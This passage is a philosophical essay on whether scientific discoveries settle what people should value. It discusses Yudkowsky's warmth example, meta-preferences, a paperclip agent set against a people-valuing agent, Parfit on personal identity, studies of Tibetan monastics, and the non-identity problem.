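*Science-informed normativity* gives a harder case, in which two people start with nearly the same value and end up living quite differently. Both refuse to coerce others and make real sacrifices for this. Then they come to think of themselves as collections of subagents, one concerned with career, another with relationships, another with morality. This raises the question of whether the moral subagent is coercing the others when it uses guilt to push them around. One person decides that only coercing other people matters,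 and keeps forcing herself to do the right thing. The other decides that he also objects to coercion within himself, and gives his moral subagent less power.

The discovery may have revealed that they had different reasons all along for thinking coercion is wrong. She may have thought so because people have no right to rule each other, and he because acting under pressure is miserable. But they may never have had a deeper reason than that coercion is wrong, in which case asking why won't help them.

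Even when there is a reason to choose one successor over another, that reason may not rest on facts alone. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen held that a fact can support a principle only because of a further principle that doesn't rest on any fact, a claim examined in *On the Theoretical Significance of G.A. Cohen’s Fact-Insensitivity Thesis*. Suppose people should keep promises because others can't carry out their projects if promises are broken. That fact supports promise-keeping only for someone who already thinks people should be able to carry out their projects. If another fact supports this further principle, it too does so only because of some other principle, and so on until one reaches a principle that needs no factual support.

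Cohen knew he was contradicting what he took to be the dominant view in political philosophy, that facts, such as those about human psychology, help to justify even the most basic principles. If he was right, embryology can tell the woman who wants to avoid harming persons what to protect only when combined with something she already valued. But his thesis is about what justifies a principle, not what its words mean. The principle about projects uses the word "people", so a discovery about people could unsettle it even if no fact was needed to justify it.

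*Two More Decision Theory Problems for Humans* observes that people's values seem to be only partly defined even in the everyday ontology they were made for, before any scientific discovery corrects it. For example, someone may have no answer when asked to compare the torture of one person with a speck of dust in the eye of each of an unimaginably large number of people. Some of the gaps that a correction seems to create in people's values may therefore have been there already.

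The argument for underdetermination therefore succeeds for people whose reasons for a value end before they reach a concept with only one successor. Whether anything else about such a person could determine which successor she should value depends mostly on her preferences about her own values and on what she does by default.

### Warmth without caloric

Yudkowsky has proposed such a default. In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, he imagines that people value warmth in the world for its own sake, and that scientists then show heat is the disordered motion of particles. Someone pictures a crowd of tiny balls bumping into each other, feels no warmth at the thought, and concludes in despair that heat does not exist.

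Yudkowsky thinks that this despair involves a hidden value judgment. Physics shows that heat isn't one of the basic ingredients of the universe, but not that only basic ingredients can be valuable. Someone who learns that her socks are only woven threads doesn't conclude that she is barefoot. He says the feeling is missing because emotions respond to the picture of the world people are born with, in which warmth is simple, and not to abstract models they learn later. So he suggests that people deliberately imagine warmth whenever they think of fast-moving particles. More generally, if *X* turns out to consist of *Y*, they should by default feel about *Y* as they felt about *X*.

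The default is clear for heat because the concept has one obvious successor. Yudkowsky also considers people who valued the "heat" of fireplaces and of chilli peppers as a single thing. After learning that the two have little in common, they might value both or lose interest in one. He says that this would take a more complicated rescue, and he doesn't claim that the default settles this case.

He also acknowledges a limit of the proposal. A person who wants to get rid of her confusion about warmth could either erase her feelings about warmth entirely or come to value molecular motion as she used to value warmth. Either way she would be *reflectively consistent*, meaning that she wouldn't want to change her values, so her wish to be consistent doesn't determine which she should choose.

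Yudkowsky instead appeals to the intuition that it doesn't seem sensible to become an agent to whom every outcome is worth zero. Most people will probably agree, but because of what they already care about. Someone who had erased her feelings about warmth would be as unmoved by this appeal as a human is by a case for paperclips.

He adds a useful test, asking what you would have valued if you had grown up knowing the truth and nobody had told you to despair over it. A child who always knew that heat was molecular motion would almost certainly enjoy warm summers. The test is less helpful for the islanders, because children who grew up among both gulls and aeroplanes might learn a rule that protects birds or one that protects everything that flies, depending on who taught them.

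### Divine commands and Alice's property

Sometimes a false theory has shaped the value itself. Suppose people believed that heat was a fluid, caloric, and concluded that this fluid was what made warmth good. After giving up caloric, they could look for the nearest thing to it, perhaps electricity, and value that. Yudkowsky suggests that they would do better to *rewind* to the good feelings they had about warmth before anyone told them about a fluid. They can then forget the theory and attach those feelings to molecular motion.

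A believer in divine commands who concludes that there is no God has the same choices. He can despair and conclude that nothing is good any more. He can keep the theory and take the closest thing to God that exists as the new authority. Some people have suggested a variant, which is to do what God would want if there were a God, much as one might take a character in a novel as a model. Or he can rewind to the feelings he had about kindness and cruelty before he attributed them to God's will. Arbital grants that each position is reflectively consistent, and says only that a confused person will probably find rewinding the most appealing and despair the least.

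Rewinding would also preserve the honesty of the woman who was honest because her ancestors required it, but only if she had some feeling for honesty apart from the ancestors, because otherwise there would be no value to return to.

Yudkowsky imagines aliens born with the sense that whatever their Hive Queen commands is right, partly because she seems to know everything. Then they begin to suspect that she doesn't. They can't return to an earlier feeling, because obedience is the earliest one they have. They might accept commands from any queen who knows a great deal, or try to build one who knows as much as possible, but Yudkowsky thinks they would be more likely to ask the Queen what to do.

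His example of Alice shows that rewinding isn't always the natural choice. Alice believes in private property and thinks it may change hands only by consent. She came to this view from an ordinary human sense of ownership and of deserving a reward for effort, and from true facts her parents taught her about the economies of East and West Germany. Then she realizes that property consists of atoms, and that her own body keeps exchanging atoms with air that belongs to everyone. She could give up the idea of ownership, or rewind and work out again what to do with her feelings about it. But she could also say that she owns a changing collection of atoms and not worry about the exact number. Her theory didn't rest on a mistake about atoms, so she has little reason to throw it away.

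Yudkowsky sees a serious problem with a rule that people should rewind past theories that rest on factual mistakes and keep the others. Many of the values people now prize most arose with the help of beliefs he considers false. For example, the Christian teaching that God created all souls equal seems to have contributed to the movement against slavery. Someone who rewound past every such belief might lose the conviction that slavery is wrong. But he thinks keeping every theory would be no better, because most people's explicit moral theories are incoherent or evil.

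He considers letting one person look at where each rule would lead and reject any result that horrifies them. But he notes that the ancient Greeks might have been horrified at how little later generations would value a glorious death in battle. He leaves open how to choose between methods of finding a successor, and these methods can disagree even when everyone has the same facts.

### Values that survive every correction

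Some people in the AI debate think this worry is exaggerated, because real values survive any change of ontology. They discuss a man who says betting is bad and then learns that every decision under uncertainty is a kind of bet. Perhaps he really values not betting, and will stick to it whatever anyone calls his other decisions. Perhaps he valued something that usually went with not betting, such as financial security, and can now pursue it directly. Or "don't bet" may have been a rule of thumb that helped him get other things he wanted. On each account, his real values don't change when he makes the discovery. Likewise, people didn't stop valuing one another when they concluded that humans are made of atoms.

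This is a fair description of many cases, and a useful warning against taking people's statements of their values too literally. But defenders of the view have also suggested that values might be defined as whatever survives such changes. The claim that values survive would then be true by definition, and no observation could count against it. If a man gave up his opposition to betting, that would prove it had never been one of his real values.

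The definition also doesn't help anyone who has to choose, because it identifies what a person valued only from what she does later. Suppose a woman loses her faith and asks what she really valued. It may have been a sense of purpose, the company of her congregation, or the truth, which she thought she had found. By this definition, she had valued the company, or perhaps the purpose, if she later devotes herself to her old congregation's charity work, and the truth if she becomes a physicist.

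One could test the view by identifying someone's real values before the correction and checking whether they survive it. Some probably would. But critics note that a devout person often can't imagine himself without God and wouldn't accept that a future unbelieving self still cared about the same things, even if that self insisted that nothing important had changed. Defenders reply that religions teach people to think this way because it keeps them in the faith. That may be so, but someone still has to decide whether to trust the person's account from before the change or the one from after it, and facts about the world don't determine which to trust.

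### Valuing with the old model and predicting with the new one

Human values may also look more robust than they are because people rarely expose them to their new world models. One writer on ontological crises imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house and crashes when a prankster replaces its everyday world model with modern particle physics.

People who learn particle physics can still act on their values. They seem to keep using their everyday model, which consists roughly of oneself, other people and inanimate things, to decide what they want. They turn to physics only when they need a better prediction. A surgeon can use the physics of X-rays and still think of a patient's pain as something the patient simply has, without needing to work out which movements of particles amount to pain.

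This arrangement explains why the physics students' tastes didn't change. It also maktheir stability poor evidence that values survive correction, since the correction never reached their values. The question returns when people must act in cases the everyday model doesn't cover. If people could copy their minds, for example, someone who believes in equal votes would have to decide whether a woman with a million copies of herself gets one vote or a million. Until such a case arises, most people can put off the decision, as the owner of the gear could put off choosing a frame of reference.

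An agent that wants to use a single model for everything might lose some of its values in the process. *Two More Decision Theory Problems for Humans* notes that people choose in several ways. They calculate consequences, follow rules, repeat what has been rewarded, and act as they think an environmentalist or an academic would if they see themselves as one. Suppose a woman who thinks of herself as an environmentalist resolves to decide only by consequences. Some of her concern for forests may have existed only as part of that role, and her estimates of consequences may leave it out. She would then lose that concern unless she noticed it was missing, which she may not do if she assumes her estimates already include everything she cares about.

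### Preferences about one's own values

Meta-preferences could determine the choice between successors where the facts don't. For instance, if the agent on the line prefers smooth utilities, it will walk on to position 99, and that preference settles what the facts left open in its case.

Meta-preferences often conflict, however. *On the limits of idealized values* discusses the theory that something is valuable for a person if an idealised version of her, who knows all the facts and has thought everything through, would value it. Applying the theory requires specifying how she should think things through, and she may have no settled view about this. She may want her values to be simple and also to match her intuitions, but have no view about how to trade one off against the other. Telling her to use a better procedure doesn't resolve the conflict, because she is undecided about which procedure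 is better. The essay compares this to telling people who disagree about the best voting method to vote on it by the best method.

Even a meta-preference that everyone shares, such as the preference for consistency, may leave several options. The essay's character Francene would rather have a holiday in New York than in San Francisco, in San Francisco than in Los Angeles, and in Los Angeles than in New York. She will pay a little for each exchange and can go round in a circle until her money runs out. When she sees this, she has good reason to change something. But reversing any one of the three preferences would break the circle:

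| Preference she reverses | Her new ranking |
|---|---|
| Los Angeles over New York | New York, San Francisco, Los Angeles |
| New York over San Francisco | San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York |
| San Francisco over Los Angeles | Los Angeles, New York, San Francisco |

There are six ways to rank three cities without ties. Consistency rules out her circular preferences, and changing them as little as possible leaves three of the six rankings. To choose among those three, she needs a further preference, perhaps about which of her feelings is strongest.

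An improved version of the person can't be relied on to choose the procedure, because a procedure can produce a person who approves of it even if the original person had no reason to trust it. If someone brainwashed her into caring only about paperclips, she might well describe the brainwashing as the moment when she understood what matters. Asking for more reflection doesn't help either. If ten copies of her think for a thousand years, she can still ask why not a hundred copies for a million, and whether another group should check their work.

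*Science-informed normativity* is more hopeful. It suggests asking whether people's standards of rationality converge as their ontologies improve, just as one asks whether their values do. Concepts such as "belief" and "preference" are open to correction too, and psychologists have already found that people have several kinds of each. The essay predicts a good deal of convergence, because results in probability theory and game theory keep adding constraints on what a rational agent can do. Its best guess, though, is that no complete account of rationality exists.

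Meta-preferences thus move the problem up a level, where they sometimes solve it. *On the limits of idealized values* says that many different procedures might lead a person to roughly the same values, and that probably few versions of anyone would want to eat as many bricks as possible. So meta-preferences can narrow the options further than the facts do. When they settle on one option, the result depends on the person's own attitudes, since someone with the same facts but different meta-preferences could settle on another.

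### Rival theories in science

Defenders of the claim that reality corrects values might reply that science has the same problem. Two theories can fit all the available evidence. In the early nineteenth century, for example, the particle and wave theories of light could both explain why light bends when it enters water. Yet people don't conclude from such cases that reality fails to correct beliefs.

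But the particle theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied that it travels more slowly. In 1850 Léon Foucault measured the difference and found that light is slower in water. No measurement could decide between the staircase and the straight line in this way, because both utility functions go with the same world model, and an agent with either one would expect the same observations.

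Some scientific questions resemble this more closely. Newton believed in absolute rest, but his own laws implied that every experiment would come out the same whether the solar system was at rest or moving at a steady speed. Physicists were eventually able to drop the question because no prediction depended on the answer. The agent on the line can't drop its question, because it has to decide whether to stop at position 90.

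When evidence can't decide between theories, scientists often prefer the simpler one, and a person could choose between values the same way. *On the limits of idealized values* asks what would justify this. Simplicity may be a good guide in physics because true theories have often been simple. But if there is no independent truth about what a person should value, simplicity can't be a guide to it, and she would need some other reason to prefer simpler values.

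Beliefs and values also don't divide exactly into what evidence corrects and what it doesn't. Arbital notes that an agent's priors, like its goals, tend to be stable under reflection. An agent that starts with a certain prior will want its successors to have the same one, updated on the evidence. A strange prior might therefore last as long as a strange goal, at least where evidence can't bear on it.

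### An agent that values people and one that values paperclips

Suppose two agents know all the same facts. One wants as many flourishing people as possible, and the other wants as many paperclips as possible. Both began with an everyday ontology, have since replaced it with a complete physics, and agree on how to translate between the two ontologies.

Both have to decide what their goals cover. The first has to decide what to do about embryos. The second knows what a paperclip in a desk drawer is, but has to decide whether a bent wire a few atoms long counts, or a clip that is too stiff to hold paper. It is easy to say what a paperclip maximiser values only while nobody needs to ask what "paperclip" means. This qualifies the suggestion in *On the limits of idealized values* that it is easy because one can imagine the programmers writing the goal into a particular slot in the maximiser's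 design.

Answering these questions gives neither agent a reason to adopt the other's goal. Let φ be their shared bridge map. Suppose it matches a new state *s* with an old state in which there are many flourishing people and no paperclips, and a new state *t* with one in which there are many paperclips and no people. Then

$$U_{people}(\phi(s)) > U_{people}(\phi(t)), \qquad U_{clips}(\phi(s)) < U_{clips}(\phi(t))$$

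The agents disagreed about the old states, and they disagree in the same way about the new ones.

Correction can make two goals converge in special cases. If one agent wanted souls to go to heaven and another wanted them to go to hell, and both learned that there are no souls, both might become indifferent between all outcomes and so no longer disagree. *Science-informed normativity* gives a less drastic example. An egoist who comes to think that personal identity is a matter of degree may begin to care about people who are partly him, which brings his values a little closer to a utilitarian's.

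The essay's other example is a change in how agents think about their choices. Suppose two exact copies of a selfish agent must each either keep one pound or give the other copy three. If they treat their choices as separate, each keeps its pound and both end up with one. If they see themselves as running the same procedure, each expects the other to choose as it does, so both give and end up with three. They then behave much as altruists would, but each still cares only about its own money and would stop giving if it learned that the other wasn't a copy.

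*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* predicts another kind of convergence, through competition. It argues that an AI must work to keep "paperclip" meaningful each time its theory of physics changes, and that in a long competition it would therefore lose to rivals that sought intelligence and power for their own sake. Even if that is right, the rivals would have beaten the paperclip maximiser without correcting its values, and the essay doesn't predict that the winners would share human morality. It also acknowledges that an AI with a crude goal might win early and prevent further competition.

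Without such competition, the two agents could keep learning indefinitely. They might come to agree on every physical fact about every embryo and bent wire and still disagree about whether to melt down a hospital's beds for the steel.

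## Persons and harm after the analysis of personal identity

The woman who resolved never to harm a person learned from embryology that no single step marks a person's beginning. The British philosopher Derek Parfit thought that people who expect such a step have a mistaken idea of what persons are. Parfit (1973) distinguished two views. On the first, being a person is a further fact, beyond the more specific facts about an embryo's body and mind, and the embryo must be either a complete person or not a person at all. On the second, being a person consists in those more specific facts and comes in degrees. He drew the same contrast for *personal identity*, which is whatever makes somebody today and somebody next year the same person.

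In a later summary of his position, Parfit (1987) claimed that most people have strong but false beliefs about what their own continued existence involves, perhaps without being aware of them. He added that giving up these beliefs might affect some of their emotions and moral principles.

### Brains, bodies and nothing further

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit defended *reductionism* about persons, the view that a person's existence consists of nothing more than a brain, a body and a series of connected physical and mental events, with no soul or other separate self. He didn't conclude that persons are unreal. *The unimportance of identity* compares a person to a bronze statue. Melting the statue destroys it but not the lump of bronze, so the two are distinct, even though the statue is nothing more than bronze in a certain shape.

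In an argument he calls the *combined spectrum*, Parfit imagines a series of operations, in each of which a surgeon replaces a different proportion of his cells with cells modelled on those of Greta Garbo at thirty. If the surgeon replaces 1% of them, Parfit wakes up almost unchanged. If she replaces them all, the person who wakes up has Garbo's body and character and none of Parfit's memories. Parfit thinks that in the middle of the range, "Is this still me?" has no answer. He finds this much more plausible than saying that he survives even when all his cells are replaced, which is absurd, or that he vanishes at some exact percentage, so that a few cells determine whether he still exists.

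A believer in souls could accept an exact percentage, since the soul might leave at that point. Parfit took the existence of souls seriously as a hypothesis about the world. *Parfitian or Buddhist reductionism* (Hidalgo 2024) notes that he thought strong evidence of reincarnation would have supported the hypothesis, and that he rejected it because there is no such evidence. To that extent, evidence about the world does correct the concept of a person.

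Parfit's other argument is about *fission*. A surgeon transplants each half of a man's brain into a body just like his old one, and both people who wake up have his memories and character. It seems wrong to say he has died, because people can survive with half a brain and both halves are alive. But nothing singles out one of the two as him, and if he is both, then two people are one person, which is a contradiction. Parfit compares the case to a chess club that splits in two. Anyone who knows which members meet on which evenings knows everything that happened, and whether the old club still exists is only a question about how to describe it.

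Parfit calls the psychological links between a person at different times *relation R*. It includes *connectedness*, direct links such as remembering an experience or acting on an earlier intention, and *continuity*, overlapping chains of strong connectedness. On his account, personal identity is relation R as long as the relation doesn't branch.

Suppose the transplant on the right fails. The man then survives as the person on the left, and has everything he could want from survival. If the transplant on the right also succeeds, his relation to the person on the left is exactly the same, and the only difference is that somebody else also exists. Parfit couldn't see how a second success could turn survival into something as bad as death. He concluded that people have reason to care about relation R, and that identity matters only because it normally accompanies relation R.

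### Concern for one's own future

Someone who believes in souls has a simple explanation for why she should dread her own operation next week more than a stranger's: the soul that will suffer is hers. If there are no souls, she needs another explanation or has to do without one.

Parfit discusses the *extreme claim* that if reductionism is true, nobody has any reason to be specially concerned about his own future. Joseph Butler objected in 1736 that John Locke's theory of identity had this consequence, which Butler thought obviously false. Parfit also discusses the *moderate claim* that relation R gives people a reason for special concern. He believed that relation R is what matters, but he thought that accepting the extreme claim and denying it were both defensible, and he knew of no argument that settled the question. So he didn't think that correcting the concept of a person determined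 what to care about afterwards.

Even the moderate claim would change people's concern for themselves. Connectedness weakens over time, as people forget things and their characters and plans change. On Parfit's view, it could be rational for a woman of twenty to care less about being seventy, because she may have so little in common with herself at that age. Parfit saw that this seems to excuse a boy who takes up smoking although he knows it may make him suffer fifty years later. He suggested that people could still condemn the boy's choice as morally wrong instead of irrational, since he is putting his older self at risk much as he might another person.

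### Johnston's defence of ordinary concern

Mark Johnston, an influential critic of Parfit, argued in "Human Concerns without Superlative Selves" that people's concern for themselves, their friends and their families never depended on believing in a soul-like "superlative self". People didn't establish that such selves exist before caring about their own futures, though they may imagine a permanent inner self when a philosopher asks what they are. "Reasons and Reductionism" (Johnston 1992) adds that some boundaries in ordinary life correspond only to people's deepest practical concerns, and that if those concerns withstand criticism, the boundaries are as deep as any can be.

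On this view, the man in the fission case may reasonably extend his concern for himself to both of the people who wake up, because the case is so unlike any he has faced before. That doesn't mean he was never concerned about his own survival as such, any more than a strange borderline case shows that a law was always about something else.

Johnston also attacked an argument he found in Parfit, which he called the *argument from below*. In Hidalgo's version it has two premises and a conclusion:

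1. Personal identity consists in other facts, for example about how someone's body or mind continues over time.
2. If one fact consists in others, only those others can have rational or moral importance.
3. So personal identity is not itself important.

Johnston replied that if materialism is true, step 2 would imply that nothing matters, because everything consists in facts about particles and their paths through space and time, and no particle matters in itself. It is more reasonable to reject step 2 and accept that a thing can have a value that its parts lack. A painting, for example, can be valuable for its own sake although its paint and canvas are not.

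Parfit conceded that step 2 is false in general, but thought it true where the connection between the two sets of facts is purely conceptual. For example, someone who knows everything about a small group of trees on a hill learns nothing new about the hill when she hears that there is a copse on it, because a copse just is a small group of trees. Similarly, if an oracle tells a man every fact about his physical and psychological continuity over the next ten years, and he then asks whether he will still be alive, Parfit thinks the oracle can only redescribe what it has already told him. But someone who knew only about the particles that make up a man called Sam would still have much to learn about him from biology and psychology, so the restricted version of step 2 doesn't imply that nothing matters.

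Johnston answered that the connection can't be purely conceptual, because nobody could find out that there are no souls just by thinking about what "person" means. Parfit's remark about reincarnation seems to commit him to agreeing. Hidalgo concludes that Parfit has not adequately answered Johnston, and that reductionists should adopt the more radical Buddhist version of reductionism that Mark Siderits has developed. On that version, persons are ultimately only a useful way of talking about bodies and mental events.

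Johnston seems to have the stronger argument here, but Parfit's argument from fission depends on the judgement that a second successful transplant takes nothing away from the man, not on step 2. Johnston can accept that judgement about fission while denying that anything follows from it about ordinary life, and it is hard to see what further fact could refute either of them. Neither believes in superlative selves, and each would let the man care about both people who wake up. They disagree about whether a woman of twenty may care less about herself at seventy because she will have changed.

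The correction therefore narrowed the value. Someone who accepts it can no longer care about the future of her soul, but she can still adopt the extreme claim, care about relation R in proportion to its strength, or care about her own survival as she always did.

### Giving away next year's money

Parfit reported that after he changed his mind about persons, he cared less about the rest of his own life and more about other people's, and that his death seemed less bad. Psychologists have since tested whether other people react the same way. The results are evidence about whether ordinary concern depends on beliefs about the self, but they can't show which reaction is reasonable.

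In *Selfless giving*, Bartels, Kvaran and Nichols (2013) told participants they had a 25% chance of winning $6, and asked how much of it they would give to the charity Save the Children. Some would receive the money in a week and others in a year. In the first study, with 125 people, those who expected to change more over the coming year gave more, but only if the money was a year away (the correlation between giving and how much people expected to stay the same was −0.26, compared with 0.04 for money a week away).

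The second study, with 155 people, changed how stable participants believed their identities to be. One group read about research suggesting that people's characters stay stable, and the other read about research suggesting that they change. The first group also judged how easily they could think of two reasons why their own identity would remain stable. The second group judged how easily they could think of ten, which is harder and should leave people less sure of their stability. When the money was a week away, the groups gave about the same amount. When it was a year away, those who had read about change gave significantly more. A third study, with 140 people at Columbia University, used only the readings and found the same pattern.

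The third study also tested possible explanations for the effect. People who had read about change were less willing to wait for larger sums of money, choosing the later payment in 18.0 out of 32 decisions on average, compared with 21.6 in the other group. Among participants who would receive their money in a year, those who were less patient gave more. This supports the explanation that they cared less about the future self who would receive the money. Concern for reputation and confidence in investing the money didn't explain the effect.

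The samples were small, and later evidence is mixed. The systematic review *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting* found that 10 of 11 experiments that strengthened people's connection to the future or to their future selves made them more patient, though some used different methods, such as showing people who wanted to lose weight a slimmer version of themselves in virtual reality. But *To Know and to Care*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, reports that a 2026 attempt to repeat a related study by Bartels and Oleg Urminsky failed. People were less willing to buy something when reminded of what else the money could buy, but unlike in the original study, this didn't depend on how connected they felt to their future selves. The failure doesn't directly concern charitable giving, but it is a reason for caution about the whole line of research.

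The experiments by Bartels and colleagues may also have left participants' concept of the self unchanged. Participants read that personality and values shift over time, which a firm believer in souls could accept. Someone who already cares about her future self to the extent that it will resemble her will care less when she learns that it will resemble her less. None of her concepts has to be corrected for this to happen, just as Hume's longing for the fruit ended when he learned how it would taste. The experiments show that concern for one's own future responds to expected change, but not what happens when people stop believing in a lasting self.

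### Monks who deny the self

Tibetan Buddhist monks and nuns are a better test because their religion teaches that there is no lasting self and that seeing this should remove the fear of death. *Death and the Self* (Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues, 2018) compared monks and nuns living in India with lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Indian Hindus and Americans.

They first asked 520 people how similar they expected to be to their present selves in a week, a year and five years, on a scale from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same). The monastics' average was 6.1, and all of them answered 0 for five years. They also rejected the statement that a core self stays the same throughout life, with an average agreement of 1.71 on a scale from 1 to 7. The Hindus expected their traits to change a good deal but believed in an unchanging core (5.38), so people can expect to change without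 rejecting a core self.

A larger group then rated how much they feared various aspects of dying within a year, including the loss and destruction of the self. In another task, participants imagined that they had six months to live and could either take the only dose of a medicine, which would give them six more months, or let it go to a stranger with the same disease. They said whether they would keep the dose if it would extend the stranger's life by one month, two months, and so on up to more than five years.

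| Group | Expected sameness (0–100) | Fear of self-annihilation (1–7) | Kept the medicine in every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 6.1 | 5.74 | 72.1% |
| Lay Tibetans | 49.0 | 3.04 | not asked |
| Bhutanese Buddhists | 52.1 | 3.63 | not asked |
| Indian Hindus | 56.8 | 3.27 | 34.3% |
| American Christians | 78.7 (all Americans) | 3.11 | 25.7% |
| Non-religious Americans | 78.7 (all Americans) | 3.33 | 31.2% |

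The monastics denied the self more firmly than any other group, but they were also the most afraid of losing it and the least willing to give up six months of life for a stranger. Even so, 95% of them said they used the doctrine of no self to cope with death. Thirty Buddhist scholars, asked how a good Buddhist should answer the questions about self-annihilation, gave low answers, averaging 2.23. The monastics' overall fear of death was no higher than that of most other groups, so the difference was specific to the fear of self-annihilation, which the doctrine should remove.

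These people weren't randomly assigned to monasteries, and they differ from American internet users in many ways besides their beliefs about the self. The choice about the medicine was hypothetical, and some monastics may have kept it because they thought their religious work would do more good than saving a stranger's life. Nichols and colleagues suspect that the monastics' training hadn't changed the sense of self that comes with remembering. Someone who remembers his first kiss feels that it happened to him, whatever he believes about selves. Buddhist philosophers make a similar distinction between a belief in the self that comes from doctrine, which argument can remove, and an inborn sense of self, which only long meditation can remove. None of the participants were long-term meditators.

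If this explanation is right, the monastics are like the physics students whose tastes didn't change when they learned quantum mechanics. They have corrected the model they use to answer questions about the self, but they still use the old one when they think about dying. That partly supports Johnston, since their concern about dying evidently doesn't depend on an explicit belief in a lasting self. But it may depend on an inborn sense of one. Johnston's argument also requires that the concern withstand criticism, not just that it be hard to change, and most of the monastics would say that theirs doesn't withstand it.

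Dor-Ziderman, Schweitzer and colleagues (2025) later studied experienced meditators in *Training the embodied self in its impermanence*. They used magnetoencephalography, which records the magnetic fields that brain activity produces, to examine how the brain keeps the thought of death away from the self. *Understanding the brain mechanisms of death denial*, a report on the same project, describes 38 meditators and 50 people who had never meditated, and says the meditators' brains showed acceptance of death where the usual response is denial. This fits the Buddhist account but is weak evidence about fear of death. *Intact neurophysiological markers of death denial in long-term ayahuasca users* (2025) used the same brain measure and found that it was modestly related to how far people said they accepted death and unrelated to how much they feared it.

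### Harm to people who would not otherwise have existed

Giving up souls also causes trouble for the other half of the woman's rule. Most people assume that an act harms someone if it makes her worse off than she would otherwise have been. If *W(p, a)* is how well person *p*'s life goes when somebody does *a*, and *b* is what would have happened instead, then *a* harms *p* when

$$W(p, a) < W(p, b)$$

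The philosopher David Boonin imagines a woman, Wilma, who wants a baby. Her doctor tells her that a child she conceives now will be blind, but that if she takes a small pill every day for two months before conceiving, her child will be healthy. Wilma finds this inconvenient and conceives at once. Her daughter Pebbles is blind and has a life well worth living.

Most people think that Wilma did something wrong, and the obvious explanation is that she harmed Pebbles. But if Wilma had waited, a different egg and sperm would have produced a different child. Pebbles would never have existed, so *W*(Pebbles, *b*) has no value to compare her life with. Even if never existing counts as zero, her life is above zero. Parfit called this the *non-identity problem*.

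Part of the problem comes from biology, since conceiving even a little later almost always involves a different sperm. The rest comes from the philosophical claim that nobody could have grown from a different egg and sperm. A believer in souls could deny that claim by holding that Pebbles's soul was next in line and would have entered whichever child Wilma conceived. Wilma would then have made Pebbles worse off, but this reply works only if souls exist.

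The problem extends from parents to public policy, because a large change of policy affects who meets whom and when they have children. Parfit asked how many people could truly say that they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and motor cars. If a country uses up its resources, people two or three centuries later may have much worse lives than the people who would have lived under conservation. But almost none of those worse-off people would have existed under conservation, so they can't complain that the country made them worse off.

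Parfit responded by looking for *impersonal principles*, which compare outcomes without asking whether they are worse for anyone in particular. He proposed that if the same number of people would live in either of two outcomes, it is worse if those who live have a lower quality of life than those who would have lived. By this principle, Wilma's choice is wrong. The principle doesn't apply when the numbers differ. The simplest way to extend it is to add up everyone's well-being, but this implies that an enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Parfit called this the *repugnant conclusion*, and in *Reasons and Persons* he admitted that he hadn't found a theory that avoided it and also solved the other problems.

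Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, thought some of these puzzles have solutions Parfit didn't consider. He suggested basing concern for later generations on a commitment to the future of humanity as a shared project. People who use up the world's resources would then fail the project, whether or not they made any particular person worse off.

Other philosophers kept the concept of harm but stopped defining it by comparison with how the person would otherwise have fared. In 1999 Seana Shiffrin proposed that harms are conditions, such as pain, disability and death, that set a person's life or experience against her will. She imagined a rich man who can give money to people on an island only by dropping gold bars from an aeroplane. One bar breaks a man's arm. The gold leaves him better off overall, but Shiffrin thinks the donor wronged him by hurting him without his consent merely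 to give him a benefit. On this view Wilma may have harmed Pebbles even though Pebbles is glad to be alive. But everybody suffers and dies, so all parents expose their children to harm without the children's consent. Shiffrin accepts this and concludes that having children is morally more hazardous than people suppose, but not that it is always wrong.

Elizabeth Harman proposed in 2004 that causing someone pain, early death, bodily damage or deformity is enough to harm her, whatever would have happened otherwise. Benefits can justify such a harm, but they don't justify it well if the agent could have given similar benefits to somebody else without causing harm. Wilma could have done that by waiting, whereas parents who have a healthy child usually had no less harmful alternative except to have no child. This gives more familiar verdicts than Shiffrin's view. Harman offers her condition only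 as a sufficient one, because a list of bad conditions can't cover every harm. A blow to the head that reduces a brilliant mathematician to average ability surely harms her, although average ability isn't a bad condition, and explaining why seems to require a comparison with what would have happened otherwise.

In *The Non-Identity Problem and the Ethics of Future People* (2014), Boonin keeps the comparative account of harm and accepts that Wilma did nothing wrong. He argues that every attempt to avoid this conclusion relies on a principle with even less plausible consequences in other cases. His position is consistent, but accepting it means giving up a judgement that many people hold more firmly than any theory of harm.

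Ben Bradley argued in 2012 that moral theory should abandon the concept of harm. His reasons don't depend on future people. Suppose an assassin shoots a man whom a second assassin would have shot if the first hadn't. The first assassin made him no worse off than he would otherwise have been, yet clearly harmed him. Or suppose a man buys golf clubs for a friend and then decides to keep them. The friend is worse off than if he had received them, but few people would say that the man harmed him. Bradley concludes that no single notion meets all the expectations people have of "harm", and that philosophers should talk directly about how acts affect people's well-being. That leaves open whether Wilma's choice was wrong, since it caused one child to exist instead of another.

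| Successor | Poisoning a living child | Wilma's choice | Having a healthy child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit's impersonal principle | bad | bad | no objection |
| Shiffrin's harm | harm | harm | some harm, needs justification |
| Harman's harm | harm | harm, poorly justified | some harm, usually justified |
| Boonin's comparison | harm | no harm | no harm |
| Bradley's well-being | bad for the child | open | good for the child |

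Everyone condemns the poisoner, so the woman with the rule can rely on it in most of her life without choosing a replacement. The facts about conception mean she can't say that Pebbles would have been better off if her mother, Wilma, had waited, but they don't settle whether Wilma's choice was bad. Asking why she cares about harm may help. If she wants children's lives to go well, whoever the children are, she should probably adopt an impersonal principle. If she thinks she is answerable to each individual she affects, she will prefer Boonin's view or Harman's. Many people care about both, and they had little reason to choose before someone pointed out the problem.

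Parfit described two medical programmes that separate these concerns. One tests pregnant women for a condition that would disable the child, and treats it. The other tests women who plan to conceive, and advises those with a similar condition to wait two months until it passes. With either programme, a thousand healthy children would be born each year instead of disabled ones, and Parfit thought the two equally worthwhile. If the number for the second programme were 1,100, his principle implies that a minister who can afford only one should choose the second. But if harm requires a victim who would otherwise have been better off, the minister has a reason to choose the first, because the same children would have been born disabled without it.

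## How medicine and law redefined death

Doctors can't leave questions about death open for decades, as philosophers can with questions about persons and harm, because they need to know whether a patient is dead before they remove her heart. Until the middle of the twentieth century, they rarely had much doubt. If a patient's heart stopped, her brain soon died for lack of blood, and if her brain stopped working, she stopped breathing and her heart stopped within minutes.

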